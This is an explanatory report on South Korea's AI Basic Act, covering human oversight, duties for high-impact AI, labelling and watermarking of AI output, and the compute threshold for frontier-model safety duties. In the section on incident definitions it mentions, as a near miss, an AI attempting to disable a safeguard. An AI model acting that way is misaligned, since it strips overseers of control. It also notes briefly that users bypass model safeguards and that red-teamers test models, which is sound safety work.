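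A company that builds on an open-source model can't always supply the same information, because it doesn't know everything about how others trained the model. MSIT advises such companies to record the model's name and version, study its known weaknesses, and focus on testing what it outputs for different inputs. They can then add filters or retrain the model for their own purpose.

### What human oversight means

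For human oversight, MSIT's guideline lets the operator choose between constant and occasional intervention, depending on the risk. The person responsible can be an existing employee. Above all, MSIT wants this person to have clear criteria for stepping in and the authority to do so at once.

The draft notice divides the work into four tasks. Before launch, the operator sets the criteria for intervention and provides a way to stop the system immediately or change what it does. After launch, it checks regularly for errors and declining performance, and trains people to understand what the system can and can't do.

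A criterion might be a low-confidence score or an output that doesn't fit the system's purpose. When a case meets the criterion, the system raises an alarm and waits for a person to review it. In one of MSIT's examples, a British health service agency uses AI to extract data from about 54 million paper prescriptions a month. Staff check only the documents on which the system's confidence falls below a set level.

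The guideline uses three levels of human involvement drawn from international standards work. With a human "in the loop", the AI only supports a person's decision, as in medical diagnosis. With a human "over the loop", the AI decides but a person monitors the result and can step in, as with a navigation system. With a human "out of the loop", the AI acts alone, for example when it recommends products. MSIT does not assign a level to each of the ten fields, so each company has to work out how much oversight its system needs.

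Choosing when to intervene is also difficult, as Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service explained at an event in Seoul in November 2026. According to 김, Jeong said that checking after the AI has finished may be too late to prevent harm, while requiring approval at every step removes much of the benefit of using AI. Jeong suggested separating the tasks that a person must check beforehand from those the AI can carry out alone. Timing is mainly a problem for AI agents, which take many steps in a short time. For a loan decision, a person usually has time to look at the file before the bank replies.

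### Who does what

The duties apply to both developers and service operators, but MSIT's guideline gives them different tasks.

| Duty | Developer | Service operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Looks for risks in design, data, training and testing | Looks for risks in actual use |
| Explanation | Documents how the AI works, its limits and its training data | Answers users' questions and tells them how to ask |
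| User protection | Makes the system safe and robust | Limits misuse, handles complaints and lets users object |
| Human oversight | Builds in alarms and ways to intervene | Stops or corrects the system when something goes wrong |
| Documentation | Keeps records for five years | Keeps records for five years |

Under the decree, if the developer has already taken the measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, a service operator that doesn't substantially change the system counts as having taken them too. This doesn't extend to human oversight or documentation, so a clinic that operates an unmodified diagnostic system would still need someone who can overrule it and would have to keep records.

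A change is substantial if it makes the AI essentially a different system. MSIT looks at changes in performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability. For example, a company that turns a general-purpose language model into a system for screening loans has changed the model's purpose so much that the company becomes the developer of a high-impact system, with all of a developer's duties.

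A service operator can ask the developer for the material it needs but may not get it, because the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. Lee Geun-woo therefore advises companies to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents. A large bank can probably insist on that, but a small company that rents a popular model will have less bargaining power.

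Under Article 34, an operator that has taken equivalent measures under another law doesn't have to repeat them, as long as an annex to the decree lists them. A similar rule may not qualify. The Credit Information Act, for instance, already gives people the right to an explanation of automated credit assessments and the right to object to them. According to MSIT's guideline, the AI Basic Act has a similar purpose but covers many more kinds of AI. A lender would have to check the annex before relying on its existing measures, and rules on credit assessments would hardly replace a full risk management plan.

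### Why the impact assessment is only a duty to make efforts

Article 35 says that an operator "must make efforts" to assess how a high-impact product could affect people's basic rights before offering it. MSIT's guideline on these assessments, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), reproduces the text. Korean statutes often use "must make efforts" when lawmakers want to encourage something without punishing those who fail to do it. An operator without an assessment has not clearly broken the law, since it can say that it tried or lacked the means.

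The Assembly's wording only partly meets the National Human Rights Commission's 2023 request. One practical argument for stopping there is that a thorough assessment takes many kinds of expertise. Beuthan and colleagues examined their diabetes program with a Council of Europe method for judging how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their 16-member team included specialists in medicine, law, ethics, human rights and computer science. Few start-ups could assemble such a team, although a simpler assessment would cost much less.

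The Act encourages assessments with an incentive rather than a penalty. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. This may persuade a company that sells software to schools or city governments to assess its products, but it gives a private bank no reason to assess a loan system that it will never sell.

However, the assessment overlaps with the binding duties. MSIT suggests using it as part of the risk management plan. An operator can hardly manage risks to people's rights without first identifying them, so a company that skips the assessment will still have to do some of the same work.

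### A bank that scores loans with its own AI

Suppose a bank builds an AI system to score loan applications and rejects everyone below a certain score. Article 2 lists loan screening, and a refusal can stop someone from buying a home or keeping a business open, so the system meets both conditions for high-impact AI. It is much less clear that the bank has any duties under the Act.

The difficulty comes from the word "provide". By definition, a developer provides its AI to others, and a service operator uses AI that a developer provided. The bank offers its customers loans, not its AI, and no outside developer supplied that AI. Read literally, the definitions cover neither of the bank's roles.

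The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this case in November 2026, as 김 reported. Kang said that the bank could argue it is exempt, and that the law should rule this out. If the argument succeeded, the bank would not even have to tell applicants that AI assesses them, so they would be less likely to question the result or seek a remedy.

Under the literal reading, the bank might also avoid the duties in Article 34 by building the system itself, whereas it could be a service operator with those duties if it bought the same system from a software company. This is odd because the applicants face the same risk in both cases.

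There is a good case for the opposite reading. The Act exists to protect people's rights, and it names loan screening as an example of high-impact AI. Banks are the most obvious users of such systems, so lawmakers probably didn't mean to leave out those that write their own software. Shin & Kim's example of the company that screens loans with its own AI, and counts as both developer and service operator, also supports this reading. Even the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, wants lighter treatment for in-house AI only if it is not high-impact, according to 박.

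The safest course for the bank is to act as if the duties apply. It would tell applicants about the AI, be ready to explain to a rejected applicant which criteria counted most, give a named employee the power to overrule the score, and keep its records for five years.

### A hiring tool whose scores a recruiter consults

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool from a software company. The tool scores 400 applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews, and a recruiter consults the scores before choosing whom to invite. Hiring is a listed field, so whether the tool is high-impact depends on how the recruiter uses the scores.

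If the recruiter reads all 400 files and often disagrees with the tool, the scores are one piece of evidence among several, and the company can argue that their effect is not significant. But if the recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring files, the tool has rejected the other 360 people without human review, however carefully the recruiter studies those 40.

김 reports that Kang sees this as a gap in the criteria. When staff consult a score, someone has to find out how much it influenced the result, and the rules should specify more clearly how much influence is enough. An employer could collect useful evidence by recording how often its recruiters depart from the ranking and whether they ever invite people with low scores. The tool's seller can't easily know how much customers will rely on the scores when it does its own review before launch, so it would be wise to assume that some will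 and to treat the tool as high-impact.

The roles are uncertain here too. The software company is a developer, but the employer might be a service operator, since it applies another company's AI to outsiders, or just a user with no duties. MSIT's guideline uses Genesis Lab's interview system as an example and describes both the applicants and the client companies' recruitment staff as users. On that view, the seller has to meet all the duties, including giving applicants advance notice. But Lee Geun-woo's advice to companies that adopt outside AI rests on the assumption that they will have to prove they met duties of their own. An employer can reduce the risk by agreeing with the seller on who informs applicants, who answers their questions and who can correct a score.

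### The dispute over "significant effect"

Companies ask MSIT's help desk about the high-impact test more than any other topic except the transparency rules. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "significant effect". In *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026), Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, says people can disagree about whether an effect is significant depending on their point of view. Because the phrase determines who has legal duties, Seon wants the criteria set out in the Act or a binding decree rather than in a ministerial notice.

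MSIT is responding with a new version of its guidelines. According to 서울신문, the ministry hopes to reduce confusion in areas such as health care and transport. More examples would help companies, but they would not answer Seon's objection, because guidelines are not binding and can change quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records that MSIT issued its guidelines on the high-impact test on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later.

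A precise binding rule, such as a minimum number of people affected, would make coverage easier to predict but also easier to avoid, and the government would have to amend the rule whenever it missed a harmful use. Seon's proposal works best for factors unlikely to change, such as how much human involvement takes a system out of the category. MSIT could put examples for each industry in guidelines.

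Kang is more concerned about which activities the fields include. The Act mentions loan screening, but companies can't be sure whether AI that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically for customers counts as high-impact. It also mentions hiring, but not what happens to employees afterwards. Kang wants the law to define these activities clearly enough for companies to predict which are high-impact, but does not want all of them to count. 김 reports that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for AI that may fall outside the Act but could still harm consumers.

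Jeon Jong-deok's bill on workers would settle part of the question about employees by extending the high-impact category to AI systems that significantly affect decisions on workers' positions, task allocation and personnel management. It would also cover people who provide labour without being regular employees, including many delivery riders. Jeon and ten other members argue that such systems can lead to excessive control and threaten workers' job security and conditions.

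If Lee Geun-woo's reading of "such as" is right, the Act already covers AI used for appraisals and promotions, and the bill would mainly remove doubt about them. It would change more for AI that assigns shifts or deliveries, because one assignment rarely affects a worker's rights as obviously as a refusal to hire. A delivery rider might lose little income from one bad assignment but a lot from a year of them. The bill would add these systems to the list of fields but keep the condition that their effect be significant. Employers and unions would still have to argue over whether to judge that effect by a single decision or by the whole year.

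## What must be disclosed or labelled as AI-generated?

Article 31 of the AI Basic Act gives operators three duties. They must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. They must label what generative AI produces. If the output is sound, an image or a video that is hard to tell from reality (a deepfake), they must make sure users can clearly recognise that it came from AI.

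Article 23 of the decree sets out the accepted forms and the exceptions, and MSIT's transparency guidelines give examples for different kinds of service. The ministry published the guidelines the day before the Act took effect and released a revised version on 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

| | Advance notice | Label on output | Deepfake rule |
|---|---|---|---|
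| Paragraph of Article 31 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Applies to | Products and services that use high-impact or generative AI | Output of generative AI | Sound, images and video from any AI system that are hard to tell from reality |
| When | Before use | When the user receives the output | When the user receives the output |
| Accepted form | Contract or terms of use, message on screen, or sign at the premises | A label people can see or hear, or a machine-readable one plus at least one notice in words or speech | A notice or label that users can clearly recognise |
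| Main exceptions | Obvious AI use; purely internal use | Obvious AI use; purely internal use | Artistic and creative works may use a less intrusive form |

The operator that finally delivers the product or service to the user owes all three duties.

### Telling users before they start

The notice concerns the service itself, so it has to come before use. According to Shin & Kim, the accepted forms are a statement in the contract or terms of use, a message on the screen, or, for an offline service, a sign that customers will see before they use it. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare their notices in Korean.

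A company can easily comply by adding a sentence to its terms of use, but few people read them. This hardly matters for a picture generator, because its pictures need a label anyway. It matters more for high-impact AI that isn't generative. For example, a bank customer may never see the output of a loan-scoring system, so one line in a long contract could be the only advance notice that AI is involved.

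The decree makes two exceptions, which can also exempt an operator from labelling. The first covers AI use that is already obvious from the product's name, the text on the screen, the outside of a device or the output itself. A chatbot called "AI Assistant" would probably qualify. The second covers AI that an operator uses only for its own internal business.

In *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026), Lee Geun-woo suggests that the second exception may cover an employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it only in-house. Job applicants would then depend on the tool's seller to tell them about the AI, although they may have no direct contact with the seller.

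Penalties also differ for notices and labels. According to Shin & Kim, a missing notice can lead to a fine, while a missing label first leads to a corrective order. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) therefore simplifies when it describes a fine for failing to label.

### Labels on what generative AI produces

An operator can use a label that people can see or hear, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, or one that only software can read, such as a line of data inside the file. An operator that chooses the second kind must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the output.

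조 attributes this extra notice to MSIT's guidelines, but Shin & Kim find it in Article 23 of the decree. Being in the decree makes the notice binding, so MSIT could not drop it just by rewriting the guidelines.

The guidelines are more relaxed about output that stays inside a service. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* explains that MSIT wrote them around actual types of service, because companies had found the Act and decree hard to apply on their own. Shin & Kim give these examples:

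- A chatbot can show a notice at the start or keep a logo in the chat window. If the screen has no room for text, an explanation can appear when the user points at a symbol.
- A voice assistant can tell the user before use, in speech or on screen, and doesn't have to repeat this with every answer. A talking appliance can carry the notice on its casing.
- A game can mark a character as AI in its name or first line of dialogue, and announce AI-generated voices when the player logs in.
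- A writing tool can show a logo in its interface and a notice before use, without labelling each text.

Once a user downloads or shares the output, a message in the interface is no longer enough. The output itself must carry the label.

| Output that leaves the service | Label for people | Machine-readable label |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Statement in the document header | File metadata |
| Program code | Project description or comments in the code | – |
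| Image | Logo in the image | Digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo in part of the picture, or a notice at the start | Digital watermark or metadata |
| Sound | Short announcement at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Slides and other files | Statement on the first slide or at the beginning | Metadata, such as the author field |

This distinction makes sense, since a person who receives a forwarded picture has never seen the app that made it. But if the label is machine-readable, that person sees an ordinary picture unless their phone, browser or social network looks for the label and displays it. The notice in words goes to whoever downloads the file, who already knows that it came from an AI app.

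The range of software that Article 31 covers is also unclear. The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. 박 reported that the Federation of Korean Industries fears this could include programs that calculate a score or a probability, so that a sales forecast would need a label. The federation wants to limit the term to AI whose purpose is to make text, pictures, video and the like. The Act lists text, sound and images as typical output, so a court might well exclude forecasts under the current definition, but a clearer one would save companies from guessing.

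Games raised a similar problem before the guidelines existed. Shin & Kim reported that in May 2025 the National Assembly Research Service told a lawmaker that a game using generative AI would probably count as an AI product. The service mentioned image generators such as Midjourney. The guidelines are narrower and focus on games in which players interact with AI or AI generates content during play. MSIT treats a film-maker who puts AI-generated effects into a film as a user. Lee compares the film-maker to a bakery, which isn't in the oven business just because it bakes bread in an oven it bought. A studio that used an image generator to paint the scenery before release looks more like that film-maker.

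### The stricter rule for deepfakes

The third duty covers sound, images and video, so a convincing fake news article in plain text would normally need only an ordinary label. An invented street scene counts as a deepfake if viewers could mistake it for a photograph, even if it shows no real person.

The guidelines require a deepfake to have a label that people can perceive, not just a machine-readable one. An image needs a visible label. A deepfake video must show its AI origin throughout, for example with a permanent logo, whereas other AI-generated video can show a notice at the start. The rule for sound seems weaker, because a short announcement at the beginning is enough, and a clip taken from the middle of a cloned voice recording would not include it.

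The operator must also consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users. Small grey text might be enough for a professional design program but not for an app aimed at children or people with poor eyesight.

The decree may allow hidden labels. According to Shin & Kim's summary, it accepts a notice or label that users can easily perceive by sight, by hearing *or with software*. A company could argue that an invisible watermark meets this test if the app includes a simple tool for reading it. But MSIT's guidelines reject machine-readable labels for deepfakes, so a company that tried this would risk a dispute with the ministry.

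Operators have more freedom with artistic and creative works, and can present the notice or label in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as at a different time from the main content or by non-visible means. These works still need a notice or label of some kind, and only in that sense is The Asia Business Daily accurate in describing clear marking of deepfakes as mandatory "without exception".

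This concession is less useful to the film industry than to a company whose own AI service makes music videos or short films directly for the public. A studio that buys an AI service is only a user, so it has no transparency duty. On Shin & Kim's reading, a streaming platform has none either, so the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the audience that AI was used.

An AI-generated singer who chats with fans comes under the rules for conversational services. Fans must be able to recognise that they are talking to AI, however creative the character is.

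### How the labels work and how they disappear

**Visible watermarks** are marks in the picture itself, usually a logo or a few words, that anyone can read without special equipment. But a user can crop out a logo in the corner, cover it, or use an editing program to fill the area with matching background. A larger mark across the centre is harder to remove but spoils the picture, so companies tend to prefer the corner.

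**Embedded metadata** is information stored in an image file alongside the picture. It can record which program made the file and when. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the software also adds a digital signature, which lets others check whether someone has altered the record. The signature can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, though. People also often lose this kind of label by accident, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites and messaging apps strip metadata when they compress an upload.

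Text can also lose its label simply by being copied. If someone copies three paragraphs from a labelled document into an email, the document's header and metadata are not copied with them.

**Signal-level watermarks**, such as Google's SynthID, are hidden in the picture or sound. In a simple version, the software makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, following a secret pattern. Each change is too small to see, but a detector that has the pattern compares it with the whole image, and over a million pixels the changes add up to a clear match. Audio watermarks make similarly small changes to the sound.

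Because the watermark's pattern is spread across the image, it can survive a screenshot, moderate compression and some cropping. Heavy editing weakens it, and a user can often destroy it by asking another AI model to redraw the picture. Only people with the right detector can check for it. One company's detector usually can't read another company's watermark, so a negative result doesn't show that the image was made without AI.

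The methods work best together. Ordinary viewers can see a logo, anyone who checks the original file can find details in the metadata, and a signal-level watermark may remain after the other two are lost. The Act doesn't require an operator to use all three.

### An image app from the first screen to a shared picture

Suppose a start-up in Seoul runs an app that turns written descriptions into pictures. It pays an American company for access to that company's image model. The American company is the developer, and the start-up is the service operator that delivers the AI to users.

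1. **Opening the app.** The first screen tells users in Korean that the app uses generative AI. If the app had "AI" in its name, the start-up might be able to rely on the exception for obvious use, but a short message costs little and avoids the argument.
2. **Viewing a picture.** A user asks for a cartoon cat. While the picture is still inside the app, a caption next to it is enough.
3. **Downloading the cartoon.** Nobody would mistake the cat for a photograph, so the start-up can choose. It can put a logo in the image, or write the AI origin into the file's metadata and show a message at the time of download. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* gives animated webtoons as a case in which an invisible watermark is acceptable.
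4. **Downloading a realistic picture.** The user then asks for a photograph of a flooded street in Busan. The deepfake rule now applies, and the picture needs a label that people can see.
5. **Posting the picture.** The user crops out the logo and posts the flood on social media as if it were news.

The fourth step is the hardest for the start-up because its software has to decide which pictures look real. A watercolour of the same street would fall under the ordinary rule, but many pictures are somewhere between a painting and a photograph. The safest design puts a visible logo on every picture except those in a plainly drawn style.

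The American company may already build a hidden watermark into every picture. That would not be enough for the flood example, but it would help the start-up with the cartoon. The start-up would still have to show the message at download and check that its own resizing and compression don't damage the watermark.

The user who posts the picture has no duty under Article 31, even if they crop out the logo, because they don't provide an AI product or service to anyone. According to MSIT's January briefing, as reported by Asia Business Daily, the operator must make sure the image has a visible or invisible watermark when the user generates it, but users who later remove the watermark, for example to make a webtoon, are not at fault. Shin & Kim likewise find no legal basis for penalising a non-operator for removing a watermark during distribution.

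The start-up has also complied with the Act, provided that its logo was clear when the user downloaded the picture. The people most likely to be fooled are strangers who see the post but never used the app. The Act can require AI companies to mark a fake, but it gives these viewers no right to see the mark.

Other Korean laws can apply to people who post AI-generated content. The Public Official Election Act bans campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, and the special act on sexual crimes punishes people who make or spread sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent. The general ban on deceptive advertising also covers advertisements made with AI, and Shin & Kim mention a bill that would require people who publish online advertisements to label AI-generated content.

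### Does the duty fall on the right company?

An obvious objection to Article 31 is that labels are easy to remove. MSIT calls watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and says they are a global trend, according to The Asia Business Daily. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to inform people who come across AI pictures in ordinary use, because most users have no reason to remove a label, and one that stays on can prevent an honest misunderstanding. The defence is weaker for deliberate fraud, because a fraudster can erase the mark, or run a freely available model on a home computer and never add one.

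ITIF goes further and counts labelling among the duties that create paperwork without making companies truly accountable. That criticism seems too harsh for the image app, which can add its logo automatically. But ITIF is right to worry about serious harm, since a label on the original download doesn't help the victim once someone has cropped it out and shared the fake.

Another complaint is that the wrong company has to do the labelling. A legal expert quoted by 조 says it would be more efficient to make model developers responsible, because they have the technical means to apply invisible watermarks. The expert also blames the Act for some of the confusion, because it requires a label without distinguishing visible from invisible ones. Critics add that an invisible watermark is hardly usable in practice if the operator must also give a notice.

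The technical argument is fairly strong. A developer can add one watermark to everything its model produces and offer one detector for it. If a thousand apps use the model and each adds its own hidden mark, a social network would need to recognise a thousand marks. A start-up using the model can put a logo on the finished image, but it may not be able to change how the model creates the image.

However, the developer doesn't control the app's screens and may not know what the app is for. It can't tell a customer at the right moment that a voice on the phone is artificial, or make a label readable for the app's particular users. Moving the whole duty to the developer would therefore create a new gap.

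Several critics, including the Federation of Korean Industries, want the Act to assign duties by role. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA (2025), which represents American technology companies, asked MSIT to distinguish between businesses that build an AI system and those that put it into a service for the public. The final rules still place the duties on AI business operators in general, with guidelines to narrow them down.

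Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, criticises MSIT's rules more broadly. The rules protect "users", a term that includes companies that build services on someone else's AI, so developers have to protect businesses that may be sophisticated and have a great deal of control over how the system operates. Park concludes that the rules put responsibility in the wrong places, and advises countries that want a lighter version of the EU's law to keep the different roles legally distinct. The article treats MSIT's approach to Article 31 as a workaround for errors in the legislation, which suggests that better guidelines alone would not solve the problem.

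### The two labelling bills

Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would amend the Act so that developers label output in a machine-readable way and service operators label it in a way that users can recognise, 안 reported. This split resembles the EU's approach. For the image app, the American company would build in the hidden watermark and the start-up would add the visible label. If a user cropped out the logo, a social network might still be able to detect the watermark.

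The bill might reduce the start-up's freedom, though. At present the start-up can give the cartoon cat an invisible label and show a single message at download. If the bill required every service operator to put a visible label, such as a logo, on the output itself, the cartoon would need one too. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting service operators give notice on the screen and requiring visible marks in the file only for deepfakes.

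The bill would also make the system depend more on developers, many of them abroad. A large company that sells access to its model can watermark a picture before sending it out, but the developer of a model that anyone can download has less control, because users who run the model themselves can often turn off the watermarking.

Under the law's present wording, a photo app might have to label a picture because AI corrected its colours or tidied up the background. Kim Woo-young's bill would remove the labelling duty if AI only helps with standard editing, or if it doesn't substantially change the data the user provided or what the data means, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* (2026). Kim wants to stop people from hiding their use of AI without discouraging normal creative work.

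Colour correction is an easy case, but generating a new background, which the bill's supporters also describe as simple editing, is much harder. Putting a plain grey background behind a job applicant's portrait changes nothing important. If the app places the same person at a protest they never attended, the picture is false even if the face is unaltered. This is a practical problem because the bill joins its two conditions with "or". A company could argue that replacing a background is standard editing and needs no label, even when it changes what the picture means. Requiring both conditions would rule out that argument.

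The bill would also replace the exception for "artistic or creative" works with one for "cultural products", a term from the law that promotes the cultural industries. The new exception would allow a notice or label in the least intrusive form necessary for people to enjoy the work. A company could rely on an existing legal definition instead of arguing about whether a television show or a game is art. But that definition covers products with economic value, so an experimental work that nobody intends to sell might fit it less well than the present wording.

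Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. 조 reported that Ahn's bill was before the committee in late September, and Lee described it as still pending in mid-November. The committee could combine the two bills, but it would have to decide whether Kim's exemption for editing also covers the developer's hidden watermark. A developer that supplies a model to thousands of apps can't know whether a particular app will use it to brighten a holiday photo or to generate a fake image of a flood.

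## Which frontier models fall under the safety duties?

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on companies that develop very large AI models. Whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computing went into training it, unlike the high-impact AI category, which depends on what people use the AI for. Lawyers and officials call AI that meets Article 32's conditions "high-performance AI". When the Act took effect in January 2026, MSIT thought that no model in the world met those conditions.

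### What a covered developer must do

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results of all this work to MSIT. Large foreign developers can submit them through their representative in Korea, according to Shin & Kim.

The life cycle starts before training. A developer might check whether the training data contains instructions for making a pathogen, then try to get such instructions out of the finished model. After release, it would watch for users who bypass the safeguards. It must reassess the risks if it later lets the model browse the web or run programs. MSIT's 2025 draft guidelines gave advice on monitoring and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package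 of Regulations*.

Article 32 doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Other countries rarely go further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares places that have no leading AI developer of their own and finds that, among them, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

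### The unfinished safety notice

The Act leaves the details to a binding ministerial notice. MSIT published a first draft on 17 September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). It was consulting on a new draft in August 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A covered developer would therefore have to submit its results to MSIT but would have no binding deadline for doing so.

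The two drafts have different timetables, and some guides for companies still give the older one. Under the 2025 draft, a developer had to submit its first results within three months of confirmation that its AI was covered, and had to submit results every year. It had one month to report a major change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident.

The 2026 draft speeds up the first incident report and adds two more. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), comments from a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, gives these deadlines:

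- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the company reports that it has happened.
- Within 7 days of that report, the company describes its initial response.
- Within 15 days of the first report, the company explains the cause, the scale of the harm, what it has done about any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat.

BSA considers 24 hours too short and notes that California's law normally allows 15 days. But under the draft, only the last report has to include the cause, so the first could probably be brief. BSA has a stronger case about the last report, since it can take more than 15 days to find out why a large model behaved as it did. MSIT could accept a provisional explanation in that report and a full one later.

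It is also unclear when the 24 hours begin. A company may suspect an incident days before it is sure, and BSA wants the period to start only once the company has confirmed the incident. That would give companies a reason to investigate slowly. A rule fairer to both sides would start the period once a company has good grounds to believe an incident has occurred.

The draft defines an incident as a case in which a malfunction or similar cause makes a risk to someone's life, body or basic rights materialize, or seriously harms public safety. Basic rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and the protection of honour, so a chatbot's false statement about a private person might count. BSA therefore wants a list of serious harms, such as death, grave injury and major property damage. A severity threshold makes sense, but that list might miss a model that leaked thousands of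 medical records.

The definition may also be too narrow. As worded in the Korean version of BSA's comments, it gives the cause as a "fault or the like" in the AI. It might not cover a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, because the model may have worked as its developer built it. The definition also leaves out near misses, such as an AI's failed attempt to disable a safeguard. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found the same omission in the EU's and California's rules.

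BSA asks MSIT to postpone the notice until the study group on the Act has finished, because the group is expected to discuss whether computing power is still a suitable criterion and who should have the duties. Otherwise, companies could prepare for rules that soon change. But the revision of the Act is a long way off, and MSIT could settle the rules on incident reports now and leave the rest for later.

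Many of the affected companies will have to do similar work elsewhere. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) reported in November that Australia planned to require risk assessments and incident reports, following the EU and several American states.

### Three conditions, all of them necessary

Article 24 of the decree sets the conditions for high-performance AI:

1. Training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
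2. The AI uses the most advanced technology.
3. It could have a widespread and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

An AI has to meet all three conditions. BSA confirms this when it describes the law, but later writes that any AI above the computing threshold is covered. That must be a mistake, because the other two conditions would then have no purpose.

Only the first condition sets a numerical threshold. A developer can calculate its total training compute, but it has to guess what MSIT will regard as the most advanced technology, which will change from year to year.

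### A total, not a speed

An operation is one simple calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations a developer uses to train its AI, however long training takes.

English texts often confuse total operations with operations per second because the abbreviations are nearly identical. "FLOPs" with a small *s* usually means floating-point operations, while "FLOPS" means floating-point operations *per second*. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an otherwise useful policy analysis, mistakenly describes high-performance AI as a system capable of 10^26 operations per second.

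No computer comes close to performing 10^26 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10^18, so reaching that speed would take tens of millions of them working together. But a rich company could perform a total of 10^26 operations over time. If a data centre has 25,000 AI chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they perform 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

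### How to estimate a model's total

Outsiders can estimate the total from two figures that some developers publish. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes during training. The standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

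Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta reports 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the model's estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, is one of the eight notable Korean models of 2025 that Digital Today lists. It has about 102 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the parameters used for each token count toward its training compute. The parameters are divided into many groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Upstage gives 12 billion active parameters per token and 19.7 trillion training tokens, which makes 6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (1.97 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

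| | Llama 3.1 405B | Solar Open 100B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | About 102 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 12 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 19.7 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Share of the threshold | 38% | 1.4% |

Upstage would have to use about 70 times as much computing as it used to train Solar Open to reach the threshold. Even wrongly counting all of the model's parameters would give a total of only 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

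These estimates cover the main training run, but MSIT's draft notice also counts all other computation related to training, such as preparing the data and fine-tuning the model afterwards. A company may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's abilities. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution". A crashed run that produced nothing would presumably not count, but a smaller test model that the developer used to learn how to build the large one is harder to classify.

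Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to measure. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing, which the simple formula leaves out. Baker Botts mentions three measurement methods in MSIT's 2025 draft guidelines: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate, and a calculation from hardware logs. The choice of method makes no difference for Solar Open, but it could decide whether the developer of a model at 9 × 10^25 has any safety duties.

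### When another company modifies the model

Under the draft notice, the duties fall on the developer of a covered AI and on any operator whose "substantial modification" brings an AI over the threshold. Suppose an American company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company continues the training with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the AI also meets the other conditions, the Korean company takes on all the duties, while the American company has none for its original model.

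BSA objects that the Korean company would have to assess risks from the model's original training, even though it may have little information about the training data or the model's known weaknesses. BSA wants the company to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create. The objection is sound, but the situation should be rare because most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the original computing. A company that can pay for 1.5 × 10^25 operations would also be a large enough customer that it could probably insist on seeing the American company's test results before signing a contract.

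BSA also wants MSIT to confirm that the duties apply to models, not to the systems companies build with them. Hundreds of chatbots and translation apps may use the same language model. Training compute is a property of the model, so it would be odd to make the owner of each app repeat the same assessment. But some risks appear only in the finished product, such as when a company connects the model to a payment system. If the duties covered only models, something else would have to address those risks.

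### Which models are covered now?

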